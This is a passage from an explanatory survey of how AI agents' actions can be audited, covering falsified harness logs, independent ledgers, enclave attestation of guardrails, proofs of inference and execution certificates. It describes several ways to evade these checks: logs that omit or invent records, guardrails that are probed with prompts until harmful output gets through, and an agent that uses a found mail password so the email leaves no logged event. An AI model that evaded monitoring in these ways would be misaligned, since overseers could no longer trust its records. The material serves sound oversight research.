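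Records can also be incomplete when nobody has tampered with them. SWE-agent, a research tool for fixing software, accepts one tool call per turn. When a model sends several at once, SWE-agent rejects the reply and prompts the model again, but saves neither the reply nor the rejection. In 28 runs with GPT-5.5, 37 of the model's 412 tool calls were missing from the records. Most were missing for this reason, and nearly all the others because they included an argument that SWE-agent rejects. SWE-agent had not carried out any of the missing calls, so the records omitted attempts but no actions that took effect. These gaps would matter little to an auditor looking for unauthorised emails, but they could mislead one checking whether the agent had repeatedly tried something forbidden.

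Dai and colleagues found that 33 of 365 unaltered records would mislead a reader, and nearly all of the 33 came from SWE-agent. A reader cannot tell from a record alone whether it is misleading.

### How well careful readers do

Dai and colleagues built the Hearsay benchmark to test whether a careful reader could still spot a false record. It uses the records of five harnesses on fourteen coding tasks. The language models Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro read each record along with the output of the failing test before the run and the code changes at the end, both of which came from outside the harness.

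With the records, the models correctly named the software fault in 74% to 91% of runs, compared with at most 17% when they had only the final code.

The readers did much worse at noticing tampering. The researchers copied 115 records and made one change to each copy, by removing an item, rewriting one or adding one that never happened. They refined their method until a strong model that saw both versions side by side could not reliably pick the altered one. A model from another vendor did slightly better than chance, so the changes were well hidden, but not perfectly. Each reader then judged single records without seeing the other version.

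| Reader | Altered records flagged | Clean records flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Human panel, majority of three | 37% | 10% |

Gemini found the most alterations, but it also flagged two in five clean records, so an auditor who relied on it would spend much of their time on false alarms. Clumsier forgeries would presumably be easier to catch.

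Omissions were especially hard to detect. When asked whether aider's records were faithful, Claude flagged 7 of the 14 with a missing reply and 5 of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek flagged honest records more often (11 of 14) than those with a missing reply (8 of 14). Claude flagged all 14 records with the invented statement about tests because they contained no test output to support it. But when asked only what had happened in the run, Claude quoted the same statement every time as the agent's own report.

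The models also overrated their evidence. They had to quote the passages behind each answer and classify them, and a mechanical rule then identified who had written each passage. The share of citations classified as resting on something other than the agent's own words was 18 percentage points higher in Claude's classification than under the rule. The gap was 46 points for DeepSeek and 55 for Gemini. A firm that uses a language model to audit its logs should therefore not rely on the model's account of how well the records support its conclusions.

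### Adding a second writer

A second writer is a party that records the agent's actions in its own log, which the agent and its harness cannot alter. Dai and colleagues built a ledger outside the harness by recording at two points that a harness cannot avoid. The harness has to call the model, so a proxy copies every request and reply. It also has to act on the computer, so another recorder logs every process that starts and every file that changes.

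A program then compares the ledger with the harness's record in both directions, much as accountants test for completeness and occurrence. Items in the ledger with no match in the record are omissions, while items in the record with no match in the ledger are inventions or rewrites. The program only compares text and does not judge whether the run looks plausible.

The comparison found every omission and every invented statement in the 28 falsified aider runs. The group also ran larger tests, which differ in how fully it had set the comparison rules before seeing the records.

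| Records | Alterations found | Clean records wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Runs on which the group developed the rules | 98 of 115 | Not measured separately |
| Held-out runs, five record formats | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115 with all exemptions; 37 with those named in advance |
| GPT-5.5 runs, three harnesses, rules fixed first | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| Two more harnesses, same rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

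The exemptions cover text that a harness legitimately writes but never sends to the model, such as the output of the last tool call. The group added some of them after reading the held-out records, so the result of only one false alarm there looks better than it should. The GPT-5.5 test is better evidence because the group committed every rule and exemption before the runs began.

The zero in that test applies only to the search for invented or rewritten entries. The search for omissions flagged 15 of the 84 clean records, but for SWE-agent tool calls that really were missing. To check that the rules were not too lax to flag anything, the group also compared 199 clean records with the ledger of a different task, and the program flagged all 199.

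In a harder test, the group gave a language model the rules, the exemptions and the ledger, and asked it to add false entries that would pass. None of its 65 attempts with new text succeeded, but all 35 that reused a genuine sentence from the same record did, because the program checked only whether the sentence appeared in the ledger. After a one-line repair, a stricter version that lets each ledger entry support only one copy stopped all 50 attempts in the second round. It also raised two false alarms on 21 clean records from one harness, cline.

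The system takes about 230 lines of code, plus 15 to 26 lines for each record format. In the GPT-5.5 test, the ledger needed roughly as much storage as the records, though the group's own version needed 2.78 times as much because it kept every rewrite of a file. The gain comes from the mechanical comparison. When the group gave the model readers the ledger as well as the record, their success at naming the fault in the original runs changed by at most about two points.

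### Where the ledger stops

A harness can mislead the model as well as the auditor. Dai and colleagues simulated this by changing a failing test's output to a pass before it reached the model or the record, so the log of model traffic also contained the false result. The process log exposed the change because it held the test's exit code, the number a program returns to signal success or failure. It did so in all 11 runs that had a failing result to change, with no false alarms in 14 control runs.

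Exit codes carry little information, however. They can show that a test failed, but not what its output contained. An email program may exit normally even after sending a file to the wrong person. The output of the last tool call never goes back to the model, so if the harness rewrites it, the change could go unnoticed because the ledger has only an exit code to compare it with. The comparison also ignores the prompts that the harness writes, so it would not catch invented text in them.

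The operator owns the ledger and could rewrite it, so Dai and colleagues retrieved the model provider's own copies of all 708 model calls in the GPT-5.5 test. Every copy matched the ledger exactly. A customer who distrusts the operator could check the ledger against such copies, but only for what passed between the harness and the model. For the two harnesses added later, the provider returned copies of only 426 of the 584 calls.

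Actions that the ledger doesn't record are a more serious limit for ordinary firms. In the GPT-5.5 test, each harness ran in an isolated network whose only exit was the logging proxy, and no connection left by another route. The document agent couldn't work in such a network because it has to reach a mail server. Every additional route needs its own recorder. If the agent can start a job on a remote machine, for example, the ledger may show the command that started it but not what the job did. The tests covered coding tasks of at most seven minutes under one operator, so they give little idea of how many routes a long-running office agent would need.

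Even a complete ledger may not be enough to verify a compliance claim. It would show that Muse Glimmer wrote a note about the finance chief's approval and submitted the return. To learn whether he had approved the return, an auditor would need a record from the system that collects his signature.

### The case for signed logs

Many firms will find a signed log much easier to adopt than an independent ledger. Aegis adds a median of 8.3 milliseconds to a tool call, and less than 23.1 milliseconds in 99% of cases, while a language model typically takes between one and thirty seconds to respond. A signed log also doesn't require the firm to store a second copy of confidential material or share that material with anyone.

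A signed log also addresses the common worry that an employee will quietly edit the record after a complaint. An outside checkpoint commits the firm to one version of events before it knows which events will be disputed. If another record later contradicts that version, the firm can't claim that its log used to be different. Most firms also have no reason to make their harness deceive anyone. In Dai and colleagues' figures, about nine in ten unaltered records contained nothing misleading.

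These are good reasons to sign logs, but they mostly concern changes made after a log is written. An operator that wants to hide a violation can more easily use a harness that never records it. The nine-in-ten figure comes from harnesses that nobody had designed to hide anything, so it is weak evidence about that case.

Aegis is better placed than an ordinary harness log to provide an independent record because it sits between the model's decision and the action. If every tool call had to pass through Aegis and the harness could not alter its records, those records would be independent of the harness, whether or not they were signed. The published tests measured attacks and delays on calls that reached Aegis, so they don't show whether a harness could bypass it.

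Signing becomes more useful once an independent record exists. In the March example, the mail gateway lists four emails, but the agent's log lists three. If the harness can still change its log once the gateway's list is available, it can add the fourth email and make the two records agree. A checkpoint that an outside party stored before the comparison would expose the late addition.

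## Proof of which program ran

A log kept by a second writer shows what an agent did, but it may not show an outsider which software was running. Suppose the firm with the document agent promises its customers that a filter checks every outgoing email for confidential material. The agent's log may contain a "filter passed" entry for each email, but the firm's own software wrote those entries, so a customer can't tell whether the filter ran. Similarly, a firm that rents a language model over the internet can't tell from the text it receives which model produced it.

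There are two main ways to prove which program produced an output. With hardware attestation, the platform that runs the program signs a statement identifying the program. With a zero-knowledge proof of inference, the provider computes a mathematical proof that a particular model turned a particular prompt into a particular reply. Attestation needs little enough computation to use today, but it requires trusting whoever makes or runs the hardware. A zero-knowledge proof removes the need for that trust but takes much more computation.

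### How attestation works

A trusted execution environment (TEE), such as an enclave, is an area of a computer that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine. The machine's owner can start a program there but, if the isolation holds, cannot read the program's memory or alter the program while it runs.

Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, use an enclave to prove that an agent's replies passed through a guardrail, a program that checks an agent's outputs or tool calls and can block them. They are concerned with developers who advertise a well-known open-source guardrail and then skip it or run a modified version. Users can't simply inspect the agent, because its prompts and other details are the developer's trade secrets. The method has four steps:

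1. The developer puts the guardrail inside a public wrapper program, f, which handles everything that goes into and out of the agent. When f loads into the enclave, the platform computes a hash of it, the measurement m. The private agent goes in afterwards and is not part of m.
2. A user sends a request x. The wrapper runs the agent under the guardrail, produces a reply r and computes a commitment to both, d = Hash(x, r).
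3. The platform signs a document that contains m and d, using a key that the developer cannot read. Certificates link this key to the platform's owner, such as Amazon or Intel.
4. The user checks the signature, works out the expected measurement from f's published code and compares it with m, then hashes the request and reply to compare the result with d.

The platform cannot verify that d describes a real exchange, because it signs whatever value f supplies. The value is evidence that the guardrail ran only because m identifies f, and anyone can read f's code and see that it runs the guardrail before computing d. The developer cannot swap in a guardrail that approves everything without changing m, and if the developer edits the reply afterwards or attaches an old document to it, d will not match the reply.

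Jin and colleagues built the system for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. They connected it to the messaging service Telegram, where users can ask the agent for an attestation. To test the system, they changed a line of the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a random byte of the signed document in 100 and the reply in another 100. Verification failed every time, as it should have. These tests show that the group implemented the hashes and signatures correctly, but the group did not test an attack on the enclave.

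The system added 34% to response times on average. Most of the delay came from encryption and routing network traffic in and out of the enclave. Producing the attestation took about 98 milliseconds, and checking it took about 5. The machine cost $0.192 an hour because the enclave has to hold the whole guardrail system in memory. That is 18.5 times the price of the $0.0104 machine that can run OpenClaw without an enclave, or roughly $138 instead of $7.50 for an agent that runs all month. The ratio would be smaller for an agent that already needs a large machine.

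### A valid proof from a guardrail that failed

The same experiments measured how often the guardrails were right. One guardrail, Llama Guard 3, is a language model that classifies content as safe or unsafe. On a set of chatbot conversations, it caught 54 of every 100 unsafe items (a recall of 0.54). Each of the 46 it missed could still carry a valid proof, because the guardrail had run. About 41 of every 100 items it flagged as unsafe were safe.

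The second guardrail, Loki, searches the web to check factual claims. It missed about 19 of every 100 false items and wrongly flagged 39 of every 100 true ones. Jin and colleagues write that nobody should present a proof of guardrail execution as a proof of safety.

A dishonest developer can make an agent less safe than these averages suggest. The guardrail has to be public for users to check its measurement, so the developer can test prompts against a private copy until harmful replies get through. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that misleads its readers while presenting a valid proof. The private agent could also exploit a flaw in the wrapper to run its own commands inside the enclave and bypass the guardrail. To prevent this, Jin and colleagues suggest that the wrapper accept only prompts and other non-executable material from the developer.

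An attestation also covers only one exchange. The developer could run a second copy of the agent outside the enclave, using the same email account. A user who demands an attestation for every reply would notice a missing one, but the recipient of an email may not know to ask for one. To support a claim about every email sent in March, the firm would still need a gateway that all the emails pass through.

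### Attesting a test result

Attestation can also show that a customer is using the same model that an auditor tested. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a protocol for a model provider and an auditor who don't trust each other. The provider wants to keep the model's weights (the numbers learned in training) secret, and the auditor wants to keep the test questions secret so that the provider can't train on them.

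First, the provider may compress the model inside an enclave, which attests that the compressed version came from the original. Second, the auditor sends encrypted test code and data to an enclave, and the provider sends the encrypted model. The enclave runs the test, and a public log records an attestation that links the score to the hashes of the model and the test. Third, a customer sends prompts to the model in an enclave and receives attestations that link the model, the prompt, the reply and the audit score. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that the operator of a self-driving car could use such records in court to show that the model driving at the time of an accident had passed its audit.

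Their prototype used a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Running it cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (word fragments), compared with $2.61 on a similar processor without an enclave and $0.12 on a graphics processor (GPU). Running the model without a GPU, which Nitro Enclaves did not support, raised the cost about 22-fold, and the enclave then roughly doubled it. The group expects enclaves with GPU support to reduce the overhead to as little as fivefold.

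The prototype answered 51.4% of questions correctly on MMLU, a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model on a GPU. An attestation would accurately report either score. It would not show that the test was good, or that the model behaved as well in use as in testing.

### TRACE

Attestations are more useful if a verifier can read them the same way across platforms. Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence (TRACE) is an open specification for attested records of an agent's run. Each record links the hardware environment, the software that ran in it, the policies applied, the classification of the data and the tools the agent used (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026). TRACE uses existing internet standards for the format of the claims and the roles of the parties, and a draft standard for entering records in a public ledger.

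OPAQUE, which sells confidential computing (the commercial name for work in TEEs), developed TRACE with support from AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute. In August 2026, the Linux Foundation announced that it would govern the specification independently of any vendor. The reference library had nearly 135,000 downloads in its first ten weeks, though automated builds can inflate download counts, and the counts don't show how many firms use the library.

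OPAQUE's chief executive, Aaron Fulkerson, says that with TRACE "we can control what they're allowed to do and prove what they actually did". This claim seems too strong for actions with effects outside the attested environment. A record could link an agent to its email tool and to version 3 of P-7, but the mail gateway's log would have to show whether the lawyer received the file. The list of applied policies also has the same problem as guardrails, because software can apply a policy check and get the answer wrong.

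### What attestation asks people to trust

Anyone who relies on an attestation trusts the company whose key signs it. In Jin and colleagues' system, that company is Amazon, which also runs the machines. They consider this trust reasonable because the developer already depends on Amazon for hosting. Amazon's signature also helps a customer who distrusts the developer, because the developer can no longer produce the evidence alone. It would be little help to someone investigating Amazon's own agents.

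Schnabl and colleagues point out that the parties could repeat the work on several vendors' hardware and let each verifier choose which attestation to believe. However, each additional platform holds a copy of the secret model and test data, so a flaw in any platform could leak both.

The isolation can fail too. Two attacks disclosed in 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, let someone with physical access to a server extract secrets from TEEs. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), which proposes a way to limit the damage from such attacks, both exploit the way current chips encrypt memory, and fixing this requires hardware changes. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracted a root secret from one generation of AMD server chips. An attacker who obtains a platform's attestation keys could sign false statements about which program ran.

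The physical attacks matter most when the operator owns the server, because the party with a reason to forge an attestation then has access to the machine. *TEE Anchor* notes that servers in a guarded cloud data centre are harder to reach. An attestation from an operator's own server room is therefore weaker evidence than one from a cloud provider with no stake in the result.

An enclave can attest only to what runs inside it. In Jin and colleagues' experiments, the agent's language model, GPT-5.1, ran on an outside service, as did the guardrail, Llama Guard 3. The attestation shows that the wrapper sent each text to the declared address and acted on the answer. The wrapper can also confirm that it reached the genuine service, but it cannot show which model the service used to answer, so even the guardrail's verdict depended on a company outside the enclave.

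In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) reviewed the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Vertex AI and AWS Bedrock as of May 2026 and found that none of them offered attested model calls through their APIs, although Google and Amazon sell the underlying TEE infrastructure. Ansari attributes the gap to the vendors' product decisions, since the technology exists.

### How a proof of inference works

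Inference is the computation that turns a prompt into a reply. A proof of inference allows anyone to check that computation without trusting the machine that performed it. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, writes the claim as

y = F(W, x, r)

where y is the reply, W is the model's weights, x is the prompt and r is a random seed for choosing among possible words. F is the exact procedure for running the model.

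The provider commits to the weights by publishing a short fingerprint of them, typically the top hash of a tree like the one Crosby and Wallach used for logs. The provider cannot later change a weight without changing the fingerprint. For each reply, the provider computes a proof, which the verifier checks using the fingerprint, the prompt and the reply, without needing the weights. If the proof is also zero-knowledge, it reveals nothing about the weights beyond what can be learned from the reply.

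In *NanoZK*, Wang (2026) splits such a proof by layer. A language model is a stack of layers, each of which turns the numbers from the layer below into new numbers. Wang's system produces separate proofs for each layer, along with commitments to the numbers that enter and leave it. The verifier checks every proof against the fingerprint of the weights. It also checks that each layer's output is the next layer's input, so a provider cannot combine honest proofs of layers run on unrelated inputs. For 32 layers, Wang puts the chance that a false computation passes at about 3 × 10⁻³⁷. Wang has measured the system only on small models and projects that it would take about 14 minutes on the smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 model.

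It may seem surprising that a verifier can check a computation with much less work than it takes to repeat it. Most of the work in a language model is multiplying matrices, and there is a simple way to check a product. Suppose a prover claims that

A = [1 2; 3 4], B = [5 6; 7 8] and AB = C = [19 22; 43 51]

where semicolons separate the rows. The last entry should be 50. Instead of multiplying A by B, the verifier picks a random vector, say v = (1, 3), and compares A(Bv) with Cv. The first is (85, 193) and the second is (85, 196), so the claim is false. For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, ordinary multiplication takes a trillion small multiplications, while this check takes about 300 million. Proof systems use more elaborate random checks, which let the verifier do without the matrices themselves.

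### What proofs cost

Proofs save the verifier work by making the prover do more. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents on blockchains, cites a proving time of 150 seconds per token for zkPyTorch on a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. At that rate, proving a 2,000-token reply would take about 83 hours. However, noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, a comparison of published figures, notes that the 150 seconds refer to a single processor core and come from a preprint that doesn't describe its experimental setup. More cores would presumably shorten the time, but the figure is hard to check without those details.

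Times per token can also be misleading. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that zkLLM, a system from 2024, needs 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. It also repeats an estimate that proving a 2,000-token reply would take 18 days, which assumes a separate proof for every token. But a model can process a finished reply in a single pass, and Xia and colleagues describe zkLLM's time of under 15 minutes as covering a sequence of 2,048 tokens. If one proof covers the whole reply, proving it would take about 15 minutes instead of 18 days.

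The fastest zero-knowledge result published in 2026 appears to be FlashProve, a research prototype that Anthropic released in November with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports a speed of about 110 tokens per second for Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion parameters, on one H100 data-centre GPU and 24 processor cores.

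| System | Model | Hardware | Reported proving time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkGPT | GPT-2 | 32-thread processor | About 22 seconds | Solberg; Wang |
| zkPyTorch | Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | One processor core | 150 seconds per token | Xia and colleagues; noze |
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 13 billion | A100 GPU | Under 15 minutes for 2,048 tokens | Xia and colleagues; Wang |
| Sable (not zero-knowledge) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | One RTX PRO 6000 GPU | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | Solberg |
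| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | One H100 GPU, 24 processor cores | About 110 tokens per second | Help Net Security |

At FlashProve's speed, proving 1,000 tokens would take about nine seconds. An earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours with the same model, according to Anthropic's technical report, as cited in Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). The company Attestable claims 53 to 77 tokens per second with a different model but has not published its code.

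FlashProve's lead over Sable is smaller than it appears in the table. Llama 4 Maverick uses only about 17 billion of its 400 billion parameters per token, while Qwen2.5 uses all 32 billion. Solberg, who built Sable, calculates that the two systems take about the same time per token for each parameter in use, though FlashProve also hides the weights.

FlashProve's speed figure counts prompt tokens as well as new ones, and it comes from proving 24 requests at once. For a single request, *Maverick* (2026), a paper on a rival method that shares the Meta model's name, cites a time of 58.8 seconds to prove one new token after a 1,024-token prompt. An agent that made 100 such model calls in a run would wait over an hour and a half if it needed each proof before acting. The operator could instead let the agent act and compute the proofs later, but then the proofs could not stop an action.

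Checking a proof takes much less computation than producing one. A FlashProve proof is about 19 megabytes, and a verifier can check it in 17 seconds on 24 processor threads or 21 seconds on one. The provider also needs about 39 minutes to commit to the weights, but one commitment covers roughly 16 million requests. Proving takes on average about 72 times as much GPU time as vLLM, a standard program for running models, and 94 times as much at the heaviest load tested. Solberg reports an overhead of 41 to 50 times for Sable, measured against Sable's own serving software, and a cost of 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request. That may be affordable for a disputed payment, but probably not for every step an agent takes.

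### What the proof covers

These systems prove computations by a slightly different model from the one most providers run. Ordinary inference rounds decimal numbers, so the order of the additions can change the last digits. This occasionally changes a word, and then the rest of the reply may differ. A proof needs a procedure with exactly one right answer, so FlashProve and Sable both replace the model with a version that uses only whole numbers.

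The replacement changes some of the model's output. Sable's version of Qwen2.5 and the original rank the same next token highest at 86.3% of positions in a standard text collection. Sable's versions of two newer Qwen models scored within two percentage points of the originals on tests of knowledge and arithmetic. FlashProve's version differs from the 16-bit model at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. These differences add up over a long reply. If they occurred independently at the lower rate, a 100-token reply would match throughout less than once in a thousand attempts.

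Ticong reports a test of this kind in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*. Of 192 replies that the ordinary version generated, none matched the whole-number model's first choice at every position. An honest provider that serves the ordinary version would therefore fail a strict check. To pass, it has to serve the whole-number version or accept a looser test, which gives a dishonest provider more room to alter the reply.

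Proofs also differ in how much of a reply they cover. By default, FlashProve checks only one new token per request. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but to a looser standard, and Solberg points out that a reply cut short would still verify as a shorter reply. Sable's proof covers the whole reply, including the random choice of words and where the model stops. But it isn't zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a secret model's weights, so he intends it for models whose weights are already public.

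FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens, far too few for most agents' prompts. Sable has handled 16,384. Neither system's proofs require trust in a chip maker, but anyone checking them must still trust the verification software. Anthropic's team used Lean to prove that FlashProve's protocol is sound. That guarantee covers a slow reference verifier written in Lean but not the fast verifier, although the two agreed on every test proof.

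### Cheaper checks

For many purposes, a customer doesn't need certainty about every token. It may be enough to know that the provider isn't routinely substituting a cheaper model. Karvonen and colleagues developed a check for this that costs the provider nothing. It uses the fact that a model's random choices are repeatable if the verifier has the seed. At each step, the model gives every possible token i a score ℓᵢ. The software adds random noise gᵢ, multiplied by a temperature setting T, and picks the token with the highest total:

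zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T gᵢ

The verifier runs its own trusted copy of the model on the prompt and reply with the same seed, and should nearly always pick the same tokens as the provider. In the group's experiments, more than 98% matched. When two tokens differ, the gap between their totals helps show whether rounding is a likely explanation. Suppose the verifier's copy gives "approved" a total of 8.31 and "accepted" 8.30. If the provider returned "accepted", the gap is 0.01, which slightly different hardware could explain. If the provider returned a word with a total of 5.10, the gap is 3.21, which is much more suspicious.

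The verifier averages these gaps over many tokens and compares the average with those from known honest runs. With 300 tokens, the method distinguished a model compressed to 4 bits from the original almost perfectly. Detecting subtler changes took thousands of tokens, and a small change in temperature was hard to detect when honest providers used different GPUs.

The result is statistical evidence about how a provider usually runs its model. This works well for detecting a switch to a cheaper model, because the switch affects every reply. It is less suitable for checking a single email, where changing a few tokens in the recipient's address could cause a violation but barely change the average. The verifier also needs the weights, so customers can't use the method on a closed model themselves.

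A second version of the method compares fingerprints of the model's internal numbers and needs only two tokens to detect the same compression. But it doesn't check how the provider chose the words, so a provider could write any text, run the right model over it and send matching fingerprints.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to check random samples of the computation. The provider uses a hash tree to commit to every internal number the model computed. The verifier then picks one number in the output at random, asks the provider for the numbers used to compute it, and checks the arithmetic against the committed weights. It picks one of those inputs at random and repeats the check, working backwards until it reaches the prompt.

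Following a path matters because errors tend to appear only in the later layers. In the group's experiments, checks of isolated numbers were often in early layers, where a false computation looked correct. Following a path also links the output to the prompt, which the provider cannot change.

This approach takes milliseconds where a full proof takes minutes, because the provider has almost nothing extra to compute, but the verifier may miss a false result. If 1% of the paths contained an error, checking 100 random paths would find one about 63% of the time, and checking 300 would find one about 95% of the time. The group's formal guarantee, which it calls other-model soundness, covers only a provider that substitutes a model with substantially different behaviour. Several natural ways of forging the numbers failed in tests on Llama 2 and an image classifier, but a better forgery might still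 succeed. The protocol also reveals some of the model's internal numbers.

The client can also do some of the checking. In *Maverick*, the client stores 3.3 gigabytes of data prepared in advance for the 400-billion-parameter Llama model and uses them to verify the server's work during the run, without adding any work for the server. This could suit a firm that wants to check its own provider, but it is probably less useful to an outside auditor who arrives months after the exchange.

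Xia and colleagues describe another approach, optimistic verification, in which everyone accepts a result unless someone challenges it within a set period. Computing the result takes little more computation than usual, and the guarantee holds as long as at least one honest party is checking. The approach suits actions that can wait or that someone can reverse, unlike an email that the agent has already sent to the wrong address.

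### Correct computation and compliance

The document agent broke P-7 when it emailed press@example.net without a grant. The email would still break P-7 if the provider attached a valid proof that the declared model, given the agent's prompt, produced the tool call that sent it. The proof concerns the equation y = F(W, x, r), which has no term for grants. If anything, the proof would help establish the violation, because the firm could no longer blame an altered model.

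A proof of inference also doesn't show that the information in the prompt is true. Dai and colleagues changed a failed test to a pass before the model saw it. A proof of inference would still have verified, because the model processed the false input correctly.

For some policies, proving which program ran is enough to prove compliance. If a regulator requires a firm to use only an approved model, a proof that the approved model produced a reply shows that the reply complied with that rule. The same is true of a rule that every reply must pass through a named guardrail. But proof that the guardrail ran doesn't show that it achieved its purpose, as the 46 unsafe items out of every 100 demonstrate.

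Proving that the policy check itself ran correctly can also close the gap. P-7 requires only a few comparisons, between the recipient, file hash and approval in the grant and those of the email. Proving that a program made these comparisons correctly takes far less computation than proving the billions of multiplications behind a language model's reply. If the check implements P-7 faithfully and its inputs are genuine, a proof that it returned "complies" shows that the email complied, whichever model wrote it. The difficulty is then to ensure that the inputs are genuine, because an enclave that receives a forged grant will still attest that the check ran correctly.

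## Certificates that tie permission, action and effect together

To show that an email met P-7, an auditor needs records of the permission (the grant), the action (the agent's tool call) and the effect (the delivery). A firm can hold a genuine record of each and still be unable to show that they belong together. The grant may cover a different file, the tool call may come from another task, or the delivery may be a second sending of an email that someone approved once.

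*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) points out that a tool history may show that an agent sent a message but not which request authorised the recipient or which policy permitted the message. Valid credentials don't solve this, because when agents delegate, every formal check can pass even though nobody can trace the final call back to an authorised task. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls this the "attribution gap".

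In *Actions with Receipts*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured how often a checker notices when someone recombines genuine records, for example by attaching a genuine citation to a different claim. The agents in the study cite a source for each claim and log their runs. With separate citations and logs, the checker caught 18% of the swapped claims. Giving both records the same run number raised this only to 23%. The checker caught 99% when a single hash covered the claim, its source passage, the events that led to it and the version of the source.

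The same method would work for the email. The recorder could compute

b = H(grant, recipient, file hash, previous event)

and sign the result. Anyone who later substituted another grant would get a different b. But a recorder that pairs the email with the wrong grant in the first place also produces a valid b. Hu and colleagues assume that their recorder is honest.

A binding must also cover what the tool will do. In *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026), approval of a code patch applies to the resulting change in the repository, whatever the wording of the request, and any alteration after the check stops the action. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) adds a limit on reuse by making each approval valid for only one action. The system marks the approval as used before it acts, so if it crashes while sending an email, for example, it can't send a second one under the same approval.

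### The contract, the events and the replay context

*Proof of Execution*, by James Rhodes and George Kang of the company AlphaBitCore, binds the records of a whole run. It divides the work among four components. The planner, which contains the language model, proposes actions. The Gateway allows or denies each one, the Effector carries out the allowed ones, and the Recorder signs an event for each step and adds it to a hash chain. Rhodes and Kang describe an execution as a triple

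x = (C, T, R)

- C is the contract. It specifies on whose behalf the agent acts, what it may do, which version of the policy applies and when the permission starts and ends. The hash H(C) identifies it.
- T is the stream of events. Each event has 18 fields, including the capability it used, the Gateway decision it relied on, the type of effect and a hash of the change. Events also name their parents, so T shows which step led to which.
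- R is the replay context. It contains what someone would need to reconstruct the run, such as software versions, tool definitions, random seeds and the responses that came back from tools.

An event is effectful if it changes stored data or acts on the outside world. A validator checks five conditions, called invariants:

- **I₁, an authorised start.** One root event eₐ allows the run, with eₐ.decision = allow and eₐ.contract_hash = H(C). The Gateway signed it while the contract was in force, and it precedes every effectful event.
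- **I₂, an authorised action.** Every effectful event e points to exactly one earlier Gateway decision g, with g.decision = allow and g.authorized_scope(e.capability) = 1. The contract is still in force when e happens.
- **I₃, no effect after a denial.** If d.decision = deny, every later event e on the same branch has e.effect_type = none and an empty change hash.
- **I₄, a sealed order.** Each event contains the hash of the one before it, eᵢ.prev_event_hash = H(eᵢ₋₁). The Recorder's signatures verify and the sequence numbers only increase.
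- **I₅ₐ, a closed envelope.** For each event, e.envelope_hash equals the hash of the matching entries in R.

The validator also checks that the records are well formed (WF), for example that no event is its own ancestor. The whole test is

PoE(C, T, R) = 1 if and only if WF ∧ I₁ ∧ I₂ ∧ I₃ ∧ I₄ ∧ I₅ₐ

If any condition fails, the validator returns "invalid" with a list of the failed conditions. If they all hold, the system can issue an Execution Attestation Certificate, a signed statement that contains H(C), a hash of the event stream, a hash of R and the time. A policy may require a successful replay before the system issues the certificate. A scheduler can wait for the certificate before it starts the next piece of work.

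The Gateway's key signs both the decisions and the certificate. If the firm controls the Gateway and the Recorder, a customer who distrusts the firm has no independent evidence.

### The email example, allowed and denied

Suppose the firm with the document agent adopts this system and has the Gateway check P-7. Leaving out minor steps, the email sent under grant g-5531 produces three events:

- e₁: the Gateway allows the run under contract C
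- e₂: the Gateway matches the email to g-5531 and allows it
- e₃: the Effector sends the email, citing e₂

I₁ holds because e₁ names the right contract and comes before e₃. I₂ holds because e₃ cites e₂, which allowed this email. There were no denials, so I₃ holds trivially. If the hashes and signatures also match, I₄ and I₅ₐ hold and the system issues a certificate.

The result depends on how precisely the firm defines a capability. I₂ compares the allowed scope with the event's capability, so for P-7 the capability must include the recipient and the file hash. If it were just "send email", I₂ would hold for an email to anyone. The invariants also don't recheck the grant. If the Gateway misread g-5531 and allowed the wrong file, the email would break P-7 and still get a certificate.

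Now suppose the agent tries to email press@example.net. The Gateway finds no grant and records a denial, d. If a faulty Effector sends the email anyway and records it as a consequence of d, the validator reports that I₃ failed. It also reports that I₂ failed, because no decision allowed the email. The certificate is refused even though every signature is genuine.

The agent might instead get approval and try again. The new attempt needs its own branch, because I₃ rules out any later effect on the denied branch. The denial stays in the record, so an auditor can tell this run apart from one in which the first attempt succeeded.

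The dangerous case is an email that leaves no event. If the agent finds a mail password in a configuration file and uses it to write to press@example.net, T still ends with the denial. All five invariants hold, and the system certifies a run in which the agent did what the Gateway had forbidden. Only an outside record, such as the mail gateway's delivery log, would reveal the email, as with the fourth email in Zhao's March example.

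### What a false certificate requires

The invariants are conditions on records, while the firm cares about what happened. Rhodes and Kang therefore define five matching guarantees about the actual run: every effect had permission, every effect stayed within the allowed scope, denied actions had no effect, the history is unaltered, and a replay gives the same result. Their soundness theorem limits the probability that an attacker can produce records that pass the validator when one of these guarantees is false:

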